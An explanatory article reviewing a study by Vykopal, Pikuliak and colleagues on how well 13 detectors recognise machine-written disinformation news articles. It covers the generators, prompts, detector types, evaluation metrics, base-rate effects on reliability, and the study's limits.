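# Ivan Vykopal's study on detecting disinformation articles written by language models

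## What did the study test, and how does a detector work?

Machine-generated text detection means telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and since late 2022 the better ones have written fluent news articles on request, including false ones. Researchers have warned for years that propagandists could use them to flood the web with disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread to push an agenda. Software that reliably recognised machine-written articles would give platforms and fact-checkers one way to sort through this material.

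In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) tested how well existing software detects disinformation articles written by language models. They had ten language models write 1,200 news articles on known false stories, added 73 false articles written by people, and ran 13 detectors over the whole collection. A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. The researchers describe the machine-written articles as "quite detectable", but the conditions favoured the detectors. Nobody tried to disguise the texts, and the researchers set each detector's cut-off score using the same articles they then tested it on, so they call their results a theoretical maximum.

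All six authors work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava. Ivan Vykopal, whom the institute lists as a PhD student, also belongs to the Faculty of Information Technology at Brno University of Technology. He and Matúš Pikuliak contributed equally, and their co-authors are Ivan Srba, Robert Moro, Dominik Macko and Maria Bielikova. The team published the final version in August 2024, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Bangkok, but the experiment reflects the field as it was in the second half of 2023.

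### The articles

The articles deal with 20 narratives, meaning false or misleading storylines, which the researchers drew from professional fact-checkers such as Snopes and Agence France-Presse. There are four each on COVID-19, the Russo-Ukrainian war, other health topics, US elections, and regional topics. They include the claims that vaccines cause autism, that the Bucha massacre was staged, and that Nigerians could print their own voting cards for the 2023 election. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a one-line title and an abstract, which is a paragraph of supporting claims.

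The detectors had to recognise the output of ten language models, called generators. Five came from OpenAI: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of the older GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie and Davinci). OPT-IML-Max and Llama-2 came from Meta, and the other three were Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral. All ten were trained to follow instructions. Vykopal's team had also tried models without that training but found them too erratic to use.

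The researchers gave each generator two kinds of prompt. The title prompt contained the narrative's title, a request for a news article about it, and the instruction "Use arguments and facts to support the narrative." The title-abstract prompt also included the abstract, which helped with generators that had no information about recent events such as the war in Ukraine. Because the generators' output varies each time, the researchers collected three articles per prompt. With ten generators and 20 narratives, this produced 1,200 texts, 120 from each generator.

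Vicuna and GPT-3 Davinci readily wrote convincing articles supporting the narratives. Falcon refused about 30% of the requests and was the only generator that tended to disagree with the narratives.

Those refusals stayed in the detection test. Human raters of seven generators' output counted 38 refusals and another 23 texts with disclaimers, all from Falcon and ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Llama-2's output instead, and counted 42 refusals and 24 disclaimers among 120 texts. That count is shaky, since GPT-4 also found 52 disclaimers in Falcon's output where people found 11. Still, a fair number of the texts were not articles, and some were probably easy to detect. One ChatGPT refusal, for example, begins "As an AI language model". The paper reports no scores with these texts left out.

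The 73 human-written articles cover the same narratives and came from fact-checking platforms and from websites commonly associated with conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Choosing false articles was sensible, because if the human-written articles had been reputable journalism, a detector could have scored well just by picking up on conspiracy talk. Since the subject matter is much the same on both sides, a detector has to rely on differences in the writing itself.

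The dataset has about 16 machine-written texts for every human-written one. The human articles are also much longer, averaging 883 words, while the generators' averages range from 122 words for Curie to 482 for ChatGPT. The researchers cut every text off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the detectors they obtained through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This narrows the gap in length but cannot close it for generators whose articles were far shorter than the limit.

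### Three kinds of detector

In *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) sort detectors into fine-tuned, statistical and black-box ones. MULTITuDE is a benchmark of 74,081 human-written and machine-generated news texts in 11 languages. Five of the disinformation study's six authors also worked on MULTITuDE, and the study's best detectors come from it, so the team was partly testing its own tools.

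A fine-tuned detector is a general language model that developers have trained further on texts labeled "human" or "machine". The model here is the large version of ELECTRA, which Google Research introduced in *ELECTRA* (2020). Its original training suits the job rather well. As *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) explains, a small network fills gaps in a text with plausible substitutes, and ELECTRA learns to tell which words are original and which the small network put in. Developers then discard the small network and adapt ELECTRA to a particular task.

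To adapt a base model to detection, Macko and colleagues collected real news articles and had eight generators write articles from the same headlines. For each training language (English, Spanish and Russian), this gave them roughly 1,000 human texts and about as many from each generator. They also trimmed the human and machine texts to similar lengths, which left a detector little chance to learn length as a clue. They trained 315 detectors, using seven base models and many combinations of language and generator. The disinformation study reports five of these, all based on ELECTRA-large, which had done best in a preliminary comparison. The machine texts used to train each detector came from a single generator, and all five of these generators, in the same or another size, are among the ten in the test. None of the training texts was about disinformation topics.

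Statistical detectors need no labelled examples. They rely on generators' tendency to choose mostly likely words. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a tool that runs a text through a language model and ranks each word among the model's predictions for that position. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" would rank near the top and "theorem" far down. The tool colours each word by whether it ranks in the top 10, the top 100, the top 1,000 or below. In the paper's tests, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

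Gehrmann and colleagues meant the colours to help human readers, and in a trial with 35 students the tool raised the share of correct judgements from 54% to 72%. Vykopal and colleagues needed an automatic verdict, so they used a simple rule from earlier research that classifies an article as human-written if at least 10% of its words fall outside the top 1,000.

Black-box detectors are mostly commercial services that return a score for a text. The study includes GPTZero and ZeroGPT, and Macko and colleagues note that neither company had disclosed its training method or data. Since then, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of them GPTZero staff, have described in *GPTZero* a neural network trained on labelled texts to tell human, AI and mixed writing apart, though its architecture remains proprietary. "Black-box" therefore describes how much outsiders can inspect, and the detector itself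 may work much like a fine-tuned one.

The full list of 13 is as follows.

| Detector | Source of the machine text in its training |
|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large (five versions) | One generator each: ChatGPT, GPT-3 Davinci, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B, OPT-IML-Max 1.3B |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector | GPT-2 |
| simpleai-detector | ChatGPT |
| Grover | Grover, an early generator of fake news articles |
| detection-longformer | 27 language models |
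| LLMDet | GPT-2 |
| GLTR | None |
| GPTZero | Ten models, according to Vykopal and colleagues |
| ZeroGPT | Nine models, according to Vykopal and colleagues |

One entry differs from the study's own list, which gives GPT-4 and ChatGPT as the training sources for OpenAI's detector. Macko and colleagues give GPT-2, which must be correct because the detector dates from 2019, before GPT-4 or ChatGPT existed.

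At best, these programs establish whether a person or a machine wrote a text. None of them checks whether it is true. Gehrmann and colleagues say that they look at the statistical signature of a text and not its content, and that detecting misinformation is a separate task. For example, one article in the test set came from asking ChatGPT to support the story that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs, but the article debunked the story. A detector that labels this article machine-written is correct, and so is one that labels a conspiracy site's own false article human-written. Macko and colleagues add that plenty of machine-written text is harmless, such as translations and proofread drafts.

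### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors return a number, usually between 0 and 1. If the number is above a threshold, which someone has to choose, the detector labels the text machine-written.

Suppose we run a detector on 100 machine-written articles and 10 human-written ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flags 2 of the human-written ones. Its true positive rate (the share of machine-written articles it flags) is 90%, and its false positive rate (the share of human-written articles it flags) is 20%.

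Precision is the share of texts given a label that really belong under it. The detector labelled 92 texts machine-written and was right about 90, a precision of 98%. It labelled 18 texts human-written, but people wrote only 8 of them, so precision for that label is 44%. Machine-written texts outnumber human-written ones ten to one, so mislabelling even a small share of them greatly lowers the second figure. The imbalance in the study is even greater.

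The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of a class that the detector labels correctly (here 90% for machine texts and 80% for human ones). It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two values:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, this gives 0.94 for the machine class and 0.57 for the human class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.75. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives this as the common definition. The average counts the small human class as much as the large machine class, so a detector that labelled all 1,273 of the study's texts machine-written would have a macro F1 of only 0.49, even though it would be right 94% of the time.

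Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some researchers calculate macro F1 with a different formula, averaging precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. The figures in Vykopal's study fit the formula in the example. For one detector, average precision and average recall are both 0.51 and macro F1 is 0.08, whereas the other formula would give about 0.51.

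All of these numbers change when the threshold moves, but AUC, short for "area under the curve", stays the same. It is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. The example contains 1,000 such pairs, so if the machine-written text scored higher in 930 of them, the AUC would be 0.93. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

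Vykopal and colleagues chose the thresholds using the Youden index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests. Medical researchers still use it to decide, for instance, what level of a substance in the blood should count as a sign of Alzheimer's disease. *Cut‐points and gray zones* describes the procedure as calculating the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at every possible cut-off and picking the cut-off where the difference is largest. At a threshold of 0.5, the example detector's index is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. A lower threshold might catch 95 machine-written articles but flag 4 human-written ones, for an index of 0.55. A higher threshold might flag no human-written articles but catch only 60 machine-written ones, for an index of 0.60. Of these three thresholds, the procedure would therefore select 0.5.

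The index counts one percentage point of wrongly flagged human articles and one percentage point of missed machine articles as equally bad. Vykopal and his coauthors applied it to the test articles themselves, separately for each detector. GLTR and detection-longformer are special cases because the paper lists a threshold of 0.50 for both and gives their AUC values only for each generator, not for the whole test set.

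## Which detectors identified the false articles best?

Three of the five ELECTRA detectors took the top three places. The best was the one trained on ChatGPT's articles, with a macro F1 of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.97. GPTZero, the better of the two commercial services, came sixth. In the table, the name in brackets after "ELECTRA" is the generator whose articles the team used to train that detector.

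| Detector | Threshold | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA (ChatGPT) | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ELECTRA (GPT-3 Davinci) | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| ELECTRA (Vicuna) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| detection-longformer | 0.50 | 0.71 | not given |
| ELECTRA (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| GPTZero | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| ZeroGPT | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| GLTR | 0.50 | 0.48 | not given |
| LLMDet | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
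| simpleai-detector | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Grover | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| ELECTRA (OPT-IML-Max) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The test included only 73 human-written articles, so small gaps in this table mean little. Vykopal and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about 0.04 either side of the leading detectors' macro F1 scores. The interval for the ChatGPT version, 0.78 to 0.86, overlaps those of the Davinci and Vicuna versions but not those of detection-longformer or GPTZero.

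In the lower half of the table, AUC is a better guide than macro F1. Five detectors have a lower macro F1 than GLTR, whose figures match those of a program that labels every text machine-written, yet four of the five rank texts better than chance. This is partly because the Youden index gives a percentage point of either kind of error the same weight. In this collection, one point is 12 machine-written articles but less than one human-written article, so with a threshold chosen by the index, many of the texts labeled "human" can be machine-written.

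### Why the ELECTRA detectors led

The researchers attribute this result to these detectors' training on news articles, which are probably similar in style to the test articles. Macko and colleagues produced the training texts by telling instruction-following generators that they were journalists and asking for a news article to fit a headline. The title prompt in the disinformation study is almost the same.

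*MAGE* (Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues, 2023), the work that detection-longformer comes from, provides independent evidence that the kind of text matters a great deal, since unfamiliar kinds of writing lowered its detector's accuracy more than unfamiliar generators did. The researchers collected human writing from ten sources, ranging from Reddit debates to scientific abstracts, along with matching texts from 27 language models. They then tested the detector on material they had left out of its training. When they left out a family of generators, the average of its accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts was still 87%. When they left out one of the ten sources, that average fell to 68%, because the detector labelled 62% of the unfamiliar human texts as machine-written.

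Training on news articles is not enough to make a detector accurate. Grover was trained on them and has an AUC of only 0.59. The five ELECTRA detectors are better evidence because they share a base model, a training procedure and a source of human-written news. They differ in which language model generated the machine-written training text, and their AUCs range from 0.25 to 0.97.

A second possible explanation is that the leading detectors were trained on text from recent generators. The training lists in the study's appendix mostly support this. The four ELECTRA versions trained on text from ChatGPT, Davinci, Vicuna and GPT-4 all have AUCs of 0.93 or more, while the three detectors trained on text from GPT-2 or Grover score between 0.59 and 0.68.

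Two detectors' results can't be explained by the release date of the generator they were trained on. OPT-IML-Max came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, but the ELECTRA detector trained on its output did worst of all. And simpleai-detector was trained on ChatGPT's own text, yet its AUC on ChatGPT's articles is just 0.72. Its training texts were answers to questions, some by ChatGPT and some by human experts, rather than articles. Grover was trained on articles, but from a different generator. The detectors' base models also differ, which complicates the comparison. Still, the best detectors were trained on texts that resembled the test articles in both genre and generator, and this resemblance seems to matter more than the generator's release date.

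A detector can do well on articles from a generator it was not trained on. According to the appendix, training on a particular generator's texts makes a detector better at recognising that generator, but the scores give little support for this. On GPT-4's articles, the ELECTRA detector trained on GPT-4 has a macro F1 of 0.90, and the one trained on ChatGPT has 0.97.

### Results for each generator

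Detector performance varied widely between generators, which the overall scores don't show. The next table gives macro F1 and then AUC for five of the detectors. Each score is based on one generator's 120 articles and all 73 human-written ones.

| Generator | ELECTRA (ChatGPT) | detection-longformer | GPTZero | OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | ELECTRA (OPT-IML-Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.12 |
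| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.12 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.93 | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| Vicuna | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.27 / 0.16 |
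| Llama-2 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| Mistral | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.27 / 0.20 |
| Falcon | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.33 / 0.51 |

The best ELECTRA detector scores between 0.95 and 0.97 on eight of the ten generators but 0.82 overall, because the balance of the classes differs. Each generator's row has fewer than two machine-written articles for every human-written one, so a few misses barely lower the score for the "human" label. In the overall test, the misses from all ten generators count against the same 73 human-written articles.

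Its one poor result is 0.73 on OPT-IML-Max, where most of the other detectors also did poorly. Vykopal and colleagues found that this generator produced the weakest text of the ten, since it often didn't follow the instructions and just continued the prompt. Someone planning a disinformation campaign would therefore have little reason to choose it, and the researchers say that in hindsight they would have left it out.

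Detection-longformer has a higher macro F1 than the best ELECTRA detector on six generators. The lead is 0.15 on OPT-IML-Max but only 0.01 to 0.03 on the other five, where the difference is due to a handful of human-written articles. Detection-longformer's overall score is lower because it does badly on Curie and Babbage, which Vykopal and colleagues call "arguably not very important models", given how limited they are. That seems fair, and the two detectors perform about equally well on the generators a propagandist would actually use.

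ELECTRA appears to do better on AUC, but the comparison may be unfair because the researchers may have calculated detection-longformer's AUC from its labels rather than its underlying scores. An AUC calculated from labels alone usually understates how well a detector ranks texts. Detection-longformer's ten AUC figures average 0.925, close to its overall macro recall (the average of its recall on human and machine texts) of 0.92. The two would coincide if the researchers had used labels, which would also explain why they give no overall AUC.

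According to the appendix, detection-longformer did well on ChatGPT, Davinci, OPT-IML-Max and Vicuna because it was trained on text from these generators. This is right for the first three, but Vicuna is not among the 27 models that Li and colleagues list. Neither are Llama-2 and Mistral, on which the detector did just as well. It may have recognised Vicuna's text because Vicuna's developers made the model by training Meta's LLaMA further on conversations with ChatGPT, and both LLaMA and ChatGPT are on the list.

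The older detectors show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector does well on Babbage and Mistral, but its AUC is 0.17 on ChatGPT and 0.22 on GPT-4. Grover's AUC is 0.10 on ChatGPT and 0.16 on GPT-4. All four figures are far worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. In nine out of ten pairs of a human-written article and a ChatGPT article, Grover rated the human-written one as more likely to be machine-written.

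The OpenAI detector's result makes sense for a detector trained on GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe GPT-2 as a family of four models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-3 Davinci has 175 billion parameters.

### The detector that ranked texts backwards

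The ELECTRA detector trained on OPT-IML-Max has an overall AUC of 0.25, so given one human-written and one machine-generated article, it scored the human-written one as more machine-like three times out of four. No threshold separates the two kinds of article well, and the one the Youden index selected, 0.99, labels almost every article as human-written.

Earlier results for the ELECTRA detector trained on OPT-IML-Max text gave no sign of this. When Macko and colleagues tested it on new English news articles from the same generator, its macro F1 was 0.98. The ELECTRA detector trained on ChatGPT text also scored 0.98 on articles from ChatGPT.

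Another result from MULTITuDE probably explains this. Macko and colleagues tested each detector on text from generators other than the one it was trained on, then calculated how the scores on different generators correlate. The generators fell into two groups, one with Davinci, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Vicuna and Alpaca (another model built on LLaMA), and one with LLaMA, OPT and OPT-IML-Max. Detectors that did well on one generator tended to do well on the others in its group, with correlations of 0.70 or higher in almost every case. Every correlation between the groups was negative, including −0.49 between OPT-IML-Max and ChatGPT and −0.52 between OPT-IML-Max and GPT-4.

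Training data looks like a better explanation for the groups than similar architectures, which Macko and colleagues suggest may be the reason. They describe the groups as OpenAI-based and Meta-based. Vicuna and Alpaca share LLaMA's architecture but fall in the OpenAI-based group, and both were trained on text that OpenAI's models had written.

The same split may have caused the backwards ranking, but this is an inference, and the split can explain only part of it. A negative correlation means that detectors that are good at recognising OPT-IML-Max tend to be poor at recognising ChatGPT, not that they rank ChatGPT's articles as more human than articles by people. The split also does not explain why this detector had an AUC of only 0.51 on OPT-IML-Max itself, although those articles came from a version with 30 billion parameters and the detector's training texts came from one with 1.3 billion.

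The scores for each generator suggest a simpler explanation, which is that this detector may have learned to treat clumsy writing as a sign of machine text. It did best on Babbage, OPT-IML-Max and Curie, which write poorly. On the other seven generators its AUC was between 0.12 and 0.20. MULTITuDE gave it plenty of clumsy writing to learn from the small OPT-IML-Max model, which also produced 143 texts of five words or fewer that the researchers removed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced none that short. Articles from conspiracy websites could easily read as clumsier than ChatGPT's prose. The same explanation would account for why Grover, LLMDet and OpenAI's detector also rate ChatGPT and GPT-4 articles as less machine-like than human ones, as all three learned from much older generators. Nobody has tested this directly on these articles.

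### Default thresholds

Several detectors needed thresholds far from the usual 0.5. Vykopal and colleagues call these detectors miscalibrated for their data, and say that adjusting the thresholds improved performance significantly. Their tables give only the scores after adjustment, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

GPTZero and the ELECTRA detector trained on GPT-4 both rank texts well, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.93, but they need extreme thresholds because GPTZero's scores are too low and the ELECTRA detector's are too high. Adjusting the thresholds largely solves this problem. GPTZero's best threshold was 0.14. Macko and colleagues report that its makers advised using 0.65 or higher to reduce false positives, but at 0.65 every machine-written article scoring between 0.14 and 0.65 would pass as human. The ELECTRA detector's best threshold was 0.99, which suggests that many human-written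 articles scored well above 0.5 and would be wrongly flagged at the default setting.

Adjusting the threshold helps very little for Grover and OpenAI's detector, whose best thresholds are 0.07 and 0.04, because they rank the articles too poorly for any threshold to separate machine-written articles from human-written ones.

Li and colleagues had the first problem with their own detector. On kinds of writing that were not in its training data, its AUC was still 0.93, but it labelled only 38% of the human texts correctly. They largely fixed this by using just 0.1% of the data from the new setting, which raised recall above 80% when both the kind of text and the generator were new to the detector.

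## How reliable would the best detector be in use?

The ELECTRA detector trained on ChatGPT's articles caught about 95% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 8% of the human-written ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on how common machine-written text is. Machines wrote 94% of the study's texts, so almost every article the detector flagged was machine-written. If machines had written only 2% of the texts, people would have written about four in five of the flagged articles.

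### Counting the errors

Vykopal and colleagues publish averages for each detector, but not the number of articles it got right and wrong. For the best detector, the averages narrow these counts to a small range. Its macro precision was 0.76, its macro recall 0.93 and its macro F1 0.82. With 1,200 machine-written and 73 human-written articles, these figures are possible only if the detector missed 58 to 63 machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 6 or 7 human-written ones. The table gives these reconstructed counts in round numbers.

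| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 machine-written articles | about 1,140 | about 60 |
| 73 human-written articles | 6 or 7 | 66 or 67 |

So about 99% of the "machine" labels were right, but only about 53% of the "human" labels.

The number of misses for each generator can be calculated from its score, assuming the researchers used the same threshold and all 73 human-written articles each time. On that assumption, the detector missed 46 or 47 of OPT-IML-Max's 120 articles, 10 or 11 of Babbage's, 3 of Curie's, and one or two each of Vicuna's and Llama-2's. It missed none from the other five generators, which include ChatGPT and GPT-4. The total is between 61 and 65, close enough to the overall estimate to suggest that the assumption is right.

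About three quarters of the machine-written articles that the detector missed therefore came from OPT-IML-Max, the generator that the researchers regretted including. The detector missed almost no articles from the generators a propagandist might plausibly choose. Without OPT-IML-Max, its macro F1 would be about 0.92 instead of 0.82, and about 80% of its "human" labels would be right.

The imbalance between the classes distorts the other measures too. The best detector made about 66 mistakes in 1,273 texts. A program that labelled every text "machine" would make 73, so the two have almost the same accuracy, 95% and 94%. Macko and colleagues had the same problem with MULTITuDE, whose test set has eight machine-written texts for every human-written one. Three statistical methods labelled everything "machine" and reached an accuracy of 89%, but a macro F1 of 0.47.

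Macro F1 gives a low score to a program that labels everything "machine", but it also changes with the mix of texts. If half the texts were human-written and the best detector's error rates stayed the same, its macro F1 would be about 0.93. GLTR scored no better than a program that labels everything "machine", but this may be due more to its fixed threshold than to its ability to rank texts. According to figures in *Who Writes What* (2025) for RAID, another detector benchmark, GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 21% at 0.75.

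Vykopal and colleagues conclude that detectors based on language models seem able to find machine-generated texts "with high precision". This is true for the "machine" label, but it is weak evidence that the detectors work well, because labelling every article in this collection "machine" would give a precision of 94%. Grover, which barely beats guessing, reaches about 97% by the same kind of reconstruction, even though it catches fewer than half of the machine-written articles.

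### When machine text is rare

Suppose a fact-checking team runs the best detector on 1,000 false articles, and machines wrote 20 of them, roughly the share that *Beyond speculation* (2025) measured among fact-checked posts from 2024. With a true positive rate of 95%, the detector flags 19 of the 20. With a false positive rate of 8%, it also flags 78 of the 980 articles that people wrote, so only about one flag in five is correct.

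The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes. The 24% figure comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that this share of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Machine-written share | Correct flags per 1,000 texts | False flags per 1,000 texts | Flags that are correct | "Human" labels that are correct |
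|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 78 | 20% | 99.9% |
| 24% | 228 | 61 | 79% | 98% |
| 50% | 475 | 40 | 92% | 95% |
| 94.3% (the study) | 896 | 5 | 99% | 53% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its "machine" labels are trustworthy in the study and untrustworthy where machine text is rare, while the reverse is true of its "human" labels. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through a similar case with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, a flag is right only 16% of the time. He explains that a true positive rate is the chance that a machine-written text is flagged, whereas a teacher or fact-checker wants to know the chance that a flagged text is machine-written.

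A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags. If 2% of the texts were machine-written and the detector still caught 95% of them, half of its flags would be correct at a false positive rate of about 1.9%, and nine in ten at about 0.2%. But a stricter threshold would also miss more machine-written texts, and an AUC of 0.97 isn't enough to work out how many. *DeGenTWeb* (Sichang Steven He and colleagues, 2026) cites results on RAID for Binoculars, a well-regarded statistical detector, in which cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts missed from 20% to 27%.

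Macko and colleagues say their ELECTRA detectors are for research and should not be used in their current form to classify texts automatically. They add that wrongly flagging human writing could do more harm than missing machine writing. The Youden index gives equal weight to the rates of these two errors.

### Judging a source by many articles

Vykopal and colleagues are more optimistic about "larger corpora" of text from the generators they tested. They believe existing detectors could distinguish these, even if verdicts on individual articles are unreliable.

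Suppose a fact-checker runs the best detector on 20 articles from one website. It should flag about 19 if a machine wrote them all, and about 2 if people did. The fact-checker could treat the site as machine-written if the detector flags at least 10. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error on one article doesn't make an error on the next more likely, a human-written site would reach 10 flags about once in a million times. Even if the true false positive rate were 17%, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. But if a single flag were enough, about 81% of human-written sites would be wrongly treated as machine-written.

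Theory also supports this. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show that as long as human and machine writing differ at all, a detector can tell them apart given enough samples from the same source. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Halving δ therefore requires about four times as many samples. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two independent texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

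The DeGenTWeb researchers tried the idea on whole websites. Their system runs Binoculars on 15 pages from a site and classifies the site by the spread of the scores. With one page per site, it wrongly labelled 0.70% of human-written sites as machine-written and missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites. With 15 pages, those rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%.

This is a large improvement, but if the errors had been independent, almost all the false labels should have disappeared. The researchers examined the remaining sites and found causes that affected many pages on the same site. One site hosted the Bible, which is very predictable to language models because it appears often in their training data. On other sites, the software had left standard disclaimers in the text of the pages.

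Errors on disinformation sites could cluster for similar reasons. The articles on one site may share a writer, an editor or a translator, and detectors respond to style. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. On texts from before ChatGPT was in wide use, editing lowered the false positive rate of the MAGE detector from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. In the worst case, the 8% false positive rate would mean that the detector flags every article from 8% of human-run sites because of their style, and collecting more articles from those sites would not help.

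The detector's misses cluster by generator. It missed almost 40% of OPT-IML-Max's articles and none of ChatGPT's, so it would flag about 12 of 20 articles from a site that used OPT-IML-Max, rather than 19. That is still far more than 2, and the researchers' claim holds up well for the generators they tested. The weak point is the false positive rate for a single human-run site, which the study could not measure because it pooled its 73 human-written articles.

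### Limits of the test

The researchers set each detector's threshold using the test articles, so they call their results a theoretical maximum and add that performance in practice "might be slightly worse". The drop would probably be slight for new articles of the same kind, because they adjusted only one number per detector.

For other kinds of text it looks too optimistic. In *Who Writes What*, the two sizes of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 3% and 7% of RAID's human-written texts at the usual threshold of 0.5. Park and colleagues report a false positive rate of 93% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on their unedited manuscripts. Differences in how each team set up the detector may explain some of that gap, but other evidence also suggests that false positives depend on the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their two detectors made fewer false positives than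 the other on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. Schnell concludes that a validation result describes only how a detector performs on the population its developers tested it on.

"Theoretical maximum" is also not quite right for macro F1, since the researchers chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is a different measure. A threshold that missed 30 machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 10 human-written ones would have a lower Youden index than theirs but a macro F1 of 0.87. It is unclear whether the detector's scores allowed such a threshold.

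The small number of human-written articles is a more serious problem. The detector falsely flagged six of the 73, or 8%, but with so few articles the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. Vykopal and colleagues give confidence intervals for macro F1, precision and AUC, but not for the false positive rate, which matters most in use. Even if the detector had flagged none of the 73 articles, its true rate could still have been 4%. Showing that a detector's rate is as low as 0.2% would take about 1,400 human-written articles without a single false flag.

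This uncertainty also affects estimates of how much machine text is in circulation. Suppose the detector flags 97 of 1,000 texts. If its false positive rate is 8%, about 2% of the 1,000 texts are machine-written. If the rate is 4%, about 6% are, and if it is 10%, false positives alone could account for all 97 flags.

The 73 articles also represent a narrow group of writers. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. He contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for one standardised exam and found no such bias. A detector might therefore wrongly flag many articles from a propaganda outlet whose staff write English as a second language, unless the detector's developers had trained and tested it on similar writing.

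The results suggest that the best detector didn't rely much on shortness to identify machine-written articles. It could in principle have done so, because many of them were shorter than the human-written ones even after the researchers cut the texts to 512 tokens. But the detector missed more of the articles by Curie and Babbage, which were the shortest, than of those by ChatGPT, which were the longest.

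Another problem with short texts is that they contain less evidence. The DeGenTWeb researchers cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several posts by the same author to provide more evidence. Vykopal and colleagues name social media posts as important future work, and their results for articles probably don't carry over to single posts.

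All the articles were in English. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but mainly discuss what it means for generating disinformation: models tend to write worse in other languages, and their safety training sometimes fails there. In MULTITuDE, detectors that Macko and colleagues trained on English texts had an average macro F1 of 0.93 in English but only 0.69 in other languages. ELECTRA-large did especially badly, and its best version wrongly flagged 65% of human-written texts across all 11 languages at the default threshold.

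Finally, nobody tried to hide that the articles were machine-written. Vykopal and colleagues concede that a determined propagandist could, and that detection "might decrease significantly" if they did. Chakraborty and colleagues had a program paraphrase machine-written texts and found that OpenAI's RoBERTa detector performed about 15% worse. Longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones after paraphrasing, so a propagandist who paraphrases everything would be easier to detect when there is more text to examine.

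## Have the findings held for newer models and real disinformation?

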